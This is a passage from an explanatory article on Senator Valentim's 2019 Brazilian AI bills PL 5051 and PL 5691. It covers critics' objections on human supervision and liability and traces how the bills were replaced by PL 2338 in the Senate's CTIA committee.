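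Valentim's written case refers to the system's "human supervisor", which suggests an individual, most likely the employee or the manager. Peixoto and Coutinho warned that an employee held liable for a company's system would be the person least able to pay. They also warned that if "supervisor" meant the user, consumers could be liable for damage caused by a product they had bought, which would reverse how consumer law works.

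The bill works even less well if the bank lets the software refuse loans by itself. That would break the rule that a person must decide, but the bill has no penalty for it, and there might be no supervisor to sue.

Brazil's Consumer Protection Code already makes companies liable for defective services, whether or not they were at fault. A shopkeeper covered by the code would probably be better off suing the bank under it than looking for a supervisor under PL 5051. A court might allow both, but the bill does not explain how the two laws would interact.

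PL 5051 would still have given the shopkeeper one clear advantage by requiring a person to be involved from the start. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, lets people ask for a review of a fully automated decision, but Parentoni and colleagues point out that another program can carry out that review.

### Merits and errors

Parentoni and colleagues approved of how PL 5051 used broad principles for a technology that changes quickly and put people before commercial interests. But they concluded that the bill contained legal errors and did not fit the way AI works in practice.

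One of the errors was that the bill did not define AI, which Peixoto and Coutinho also criticized. Without a definition, it is hard to know whether the rules cover a spam filter as well as a medical system. Parentoni and colleagues also objected that compulsory human supervision contradicted the LGPD. This objection is weaker, since a new law can change an old one, but the bill should have made clear that it was doing so. They also called the 45-day period before the law took effect useless, because that is already the default in Brazil, and recommended six to twelve months so that people could adapt.

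They objected mainly to Article 4. Some AI systems only provide information, like a phone assistant that lists nearby restaurants. Others recommend a decision, like software that suggests treatments to a doctor. A third kind makes the decision itself, like self-driving cars and the software online banks use to set credit limits. They argued that the bill would have made this third kind unworkable, even for dangerous jobs that machines should do instead of people.

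Parentoni and colleagues also doubted that a supervisor should pay for damage that nobody could have foreseen. In their example, a self-driving car passes more than 10,000 hours of tests. Then the wind blows a plastic bag across the road, and the car mistakes it for a child, swerves and causes an accident. Every part may have worked properly, and the manufacturer may have been careful. Making someone pay for every such accident could keep useful products off the market or make them much more expensive. But the injured person has to bear the cost if nobody else does, and Parentoni and colleagues accepted that this question had no simple answer.

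Peixoto and Coutinho wanted the law to focus on good practice in testing, checking and controlling AI systems. They also asked whether Brazil needed a law to say that AI must respect dignity, freedom and equality, which the constitution already protects.

In *Parecer sobre a Normatização de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Brasil* (2022), the lawyer Rafael De Conti proposed a very different answer to the liability problem. Each AI would be a legal person, like a company, with its own capital to pay for damage. If that capital ran out, the company that created the AI would pay. The refused shopkeeper would then know whom to sue, but it is not obvious what the extra legal person would add, since the company would have to cover any shortfall.

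Some of the criticism goes too far. Parentoni and colleagues feared that the clause on gradual adoption would prevent the rapid, large-scale use of an experimental AI system to detect COVID-19. But that clause is a guideline for governments, and the bill does not ban rapid adoption. They also complained that PL 5051 ignored algorithmic bias, Brazilian industry and international cooperation. PL 5691, however, covers bias and cooperation with foreign institutions, and its tax incentives could help Brazilian companies.

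They agreed with the human-decision rule for awarding government contracts, where they wrote that an official has to make the decision, give reasons and answer for it, so AI should only inform and advise. Valentim's mistake was to apply the same rule to everything.

Rogério Carvalho, a PT senator for Sergipe and the bill's rapporteur in the Senate's science committee, viewed PL 5691 more favourably. He recommended approving it with additions on data protection, accountability and copyright. He liked that it set out a policy without telling the executive how to organize itself, and found it compatible with the AI strategy the federal government had adopted in April 2021. But that also suggests the bill would have changed little, since Brazil by then had the kind of strategy Valentim had called for.

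### How PL 2338 replaced his bills

In 2019, Carvalho had also asked for a public hearing on both bills. The science committee declared the request moot in March 2022, according to Senado Federal's *Requerimento da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação, Comunicação e Informática n° 79* (2019).

By then the Senate was working on a broader law. In February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to help draft a single replacement for PL 5051/2019 and two later bills, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021 (Senado Federal, 2022). The commission finished that December, and Pacheco used much of its draft in his own bill, PL 2338/2023.

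The Senate created the CTIA on 15 August 2023, and Valentim was one of its 13 full members from the start. By June 2024 the committee was considering ten bills, including his two. The rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes, a Liberal Party senator for Tocantins.

In *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) recommended approving PL 2338 in a rewritten form and declaring the other nine bills moot, so the Senate would no longer need to vote on them. He described Valentim's two bills as mainly statements of principle and wrote that the new text generally covered them. He did not reject them on their merits.

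Gomes rejected Valentim's most distinctive idea, that AI must always be auxiliary to human decisions. Valentim had proposed an amendment to PL 872/2021, a bill by Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, that repeated this rule and the other central rule of PL 5051, which makes the supervisor liable for damage. Gomes wrote that the rule on human decisions was the only proposal on principles he had left out.

His reason, similar to that of Parentoni and colleagues, was that many systems exist to work without supervision. A digital camera adjusts its own settings for people who don't know how, and systems that protect electrical equipment have to react faster than any human can. PL 5051 allows for different forms of supervision, so a light check might have been enough for a camera. But it would be hard to describe the camera as merely helping someone to decide.

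The CTIA approved Gomes's report on 5 December 2024. The full Senate agreed the same day to treat the bill as urgent, but senators wanted more time to read it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024). They passed it on 10 December. As a result, PL 5051, PL 5691 and five other bills became moot and were archived, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 3592, de 2023* (2023).

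The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. Senado Federal's record lists no steps after 17 March 2025 and does not cover the Chamber's proceedings, so it does not show whether deputies had voted on the bill by December 2026.

### What PL 2338 has in common with his bills

The table compares Valentim's bills with the version of PL 2338 that Gomes proposed in June 2024. Some details may have changed before the Senate voted in December.

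| Subject | Valentim's bills (2019) | Gomes's version of PL 2338 (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A person always makes the decision (PL 5051) | Supervision depends on the risk; some systems may decide alone |
| Liability for damage | The system's supervisor (PL 5051) | The ordinary rules of the Civil Code and Consumer Protection Code |
| Work | Value human work; protect and train workers (both bills) | Value human work; reduce AI's harm to workers |
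| Bias | Decisions must be free of discriminatory bias (PL 5691) | A right to have discriminatory bias corrected |
| Enforcement | No penalties or regulator (both bills) | Risk categories, a regulator and penalties |

Gomes's version would have treated the shopkeeper's case differently. It classed credit assessment as high-risk, even though Carlos Viana, the CTIA's president, had proposed taking it off the list. The software could have refused the loan by itself, but the shopkeeper would have had the right to receive an explanation, challenge the refusal and ask for a human review. If a human review was impossible or took disproportionate effort, the bank could have offered another kind of review. A claim for damages would have followed the ordinary rules, with no need to find a supervisor.

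Valentim's bills and PL 2338 share many principles, but that does not prove he influenced it. Gomes noted that nearly all the bills called for AI to be transparent, safe and free of discrimination. Peixoto and Coutinho found some of the same principles in guidance from the OECD, an international economic organization, so the drafters may have drawn on common sources.

There is better evidence that PL 5051 helped start the process, because it was one of the three bills the jurists' commission had to replace. Parentoni and colleagues also mention rumours that the federal government opened its 2019 consultation on an AI strategy in response to Valentim's bills, to regain the lead on the subject. But they offer no proof, and the government had already mentioned such a strategy in 2018.

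### AI beside his other work

Valentim's amendment shows that his interest in AI continued past 2019. PL 872 dates from 2021, so he was still defending the central idea of his first bill that year or later. His seat on the CTIA gave him a chance to help write the law that replaced it.

He does not seem to have played a leading role there. Gomes's June 2024 report covers six amendments to PL 2338, all by other senators. Valentim may have proposed some in the six months between the report and the vote. Holding a seat also does not show what he thought of the final text.

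Valentim's committee seats in 2025 suggest other priorities. That February, the PSDB nominated him to the Public Security Committee and gave its places on the science committee to its other two senators. The Senado Federal membership list shows three vacant substitute seats for his parliamentary bloc on the science committee, so lack of room does not explain his absence.

The October 2026 profile by Senado Notícias, which stresses his work on public security, does not mention AI. It listed only bills that the Senate had approved, and the Senate had archived his two on AI, so the omission is limited evidence of his priorities. The emphasis on public security is stronger evidence, and it fits his committee seats and most of his better-known bills.

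The AI bills have more in common with his work on labour than with his police career. Both bills call for the protection of workers, and neither mentions policing. Gomes's version of PL 2338 banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime and restricted live facial recognition in public places. The one known amendment from Valentim, a former police captain, was about human decisions in general rather than these policing rules.

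These two bills may not be his only ones on technology. In August 2019, a month before PL 5051, the Senate sent another of his bills to the science committee, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 4496, de 2019* (2019). His speeches, or AI bills from later years, could also change this assessment. Bills and committee lists show his formal roles but are a poor guide to how much time he spent on a subject.

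The two bills are an even poorer guide to his views on today's AI. He wrote both before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use, and the risks he described in 2019 were mistakes by automated systems and harm to workers. Neither bill indicates what he thinks about the dangers of much more capable systems.
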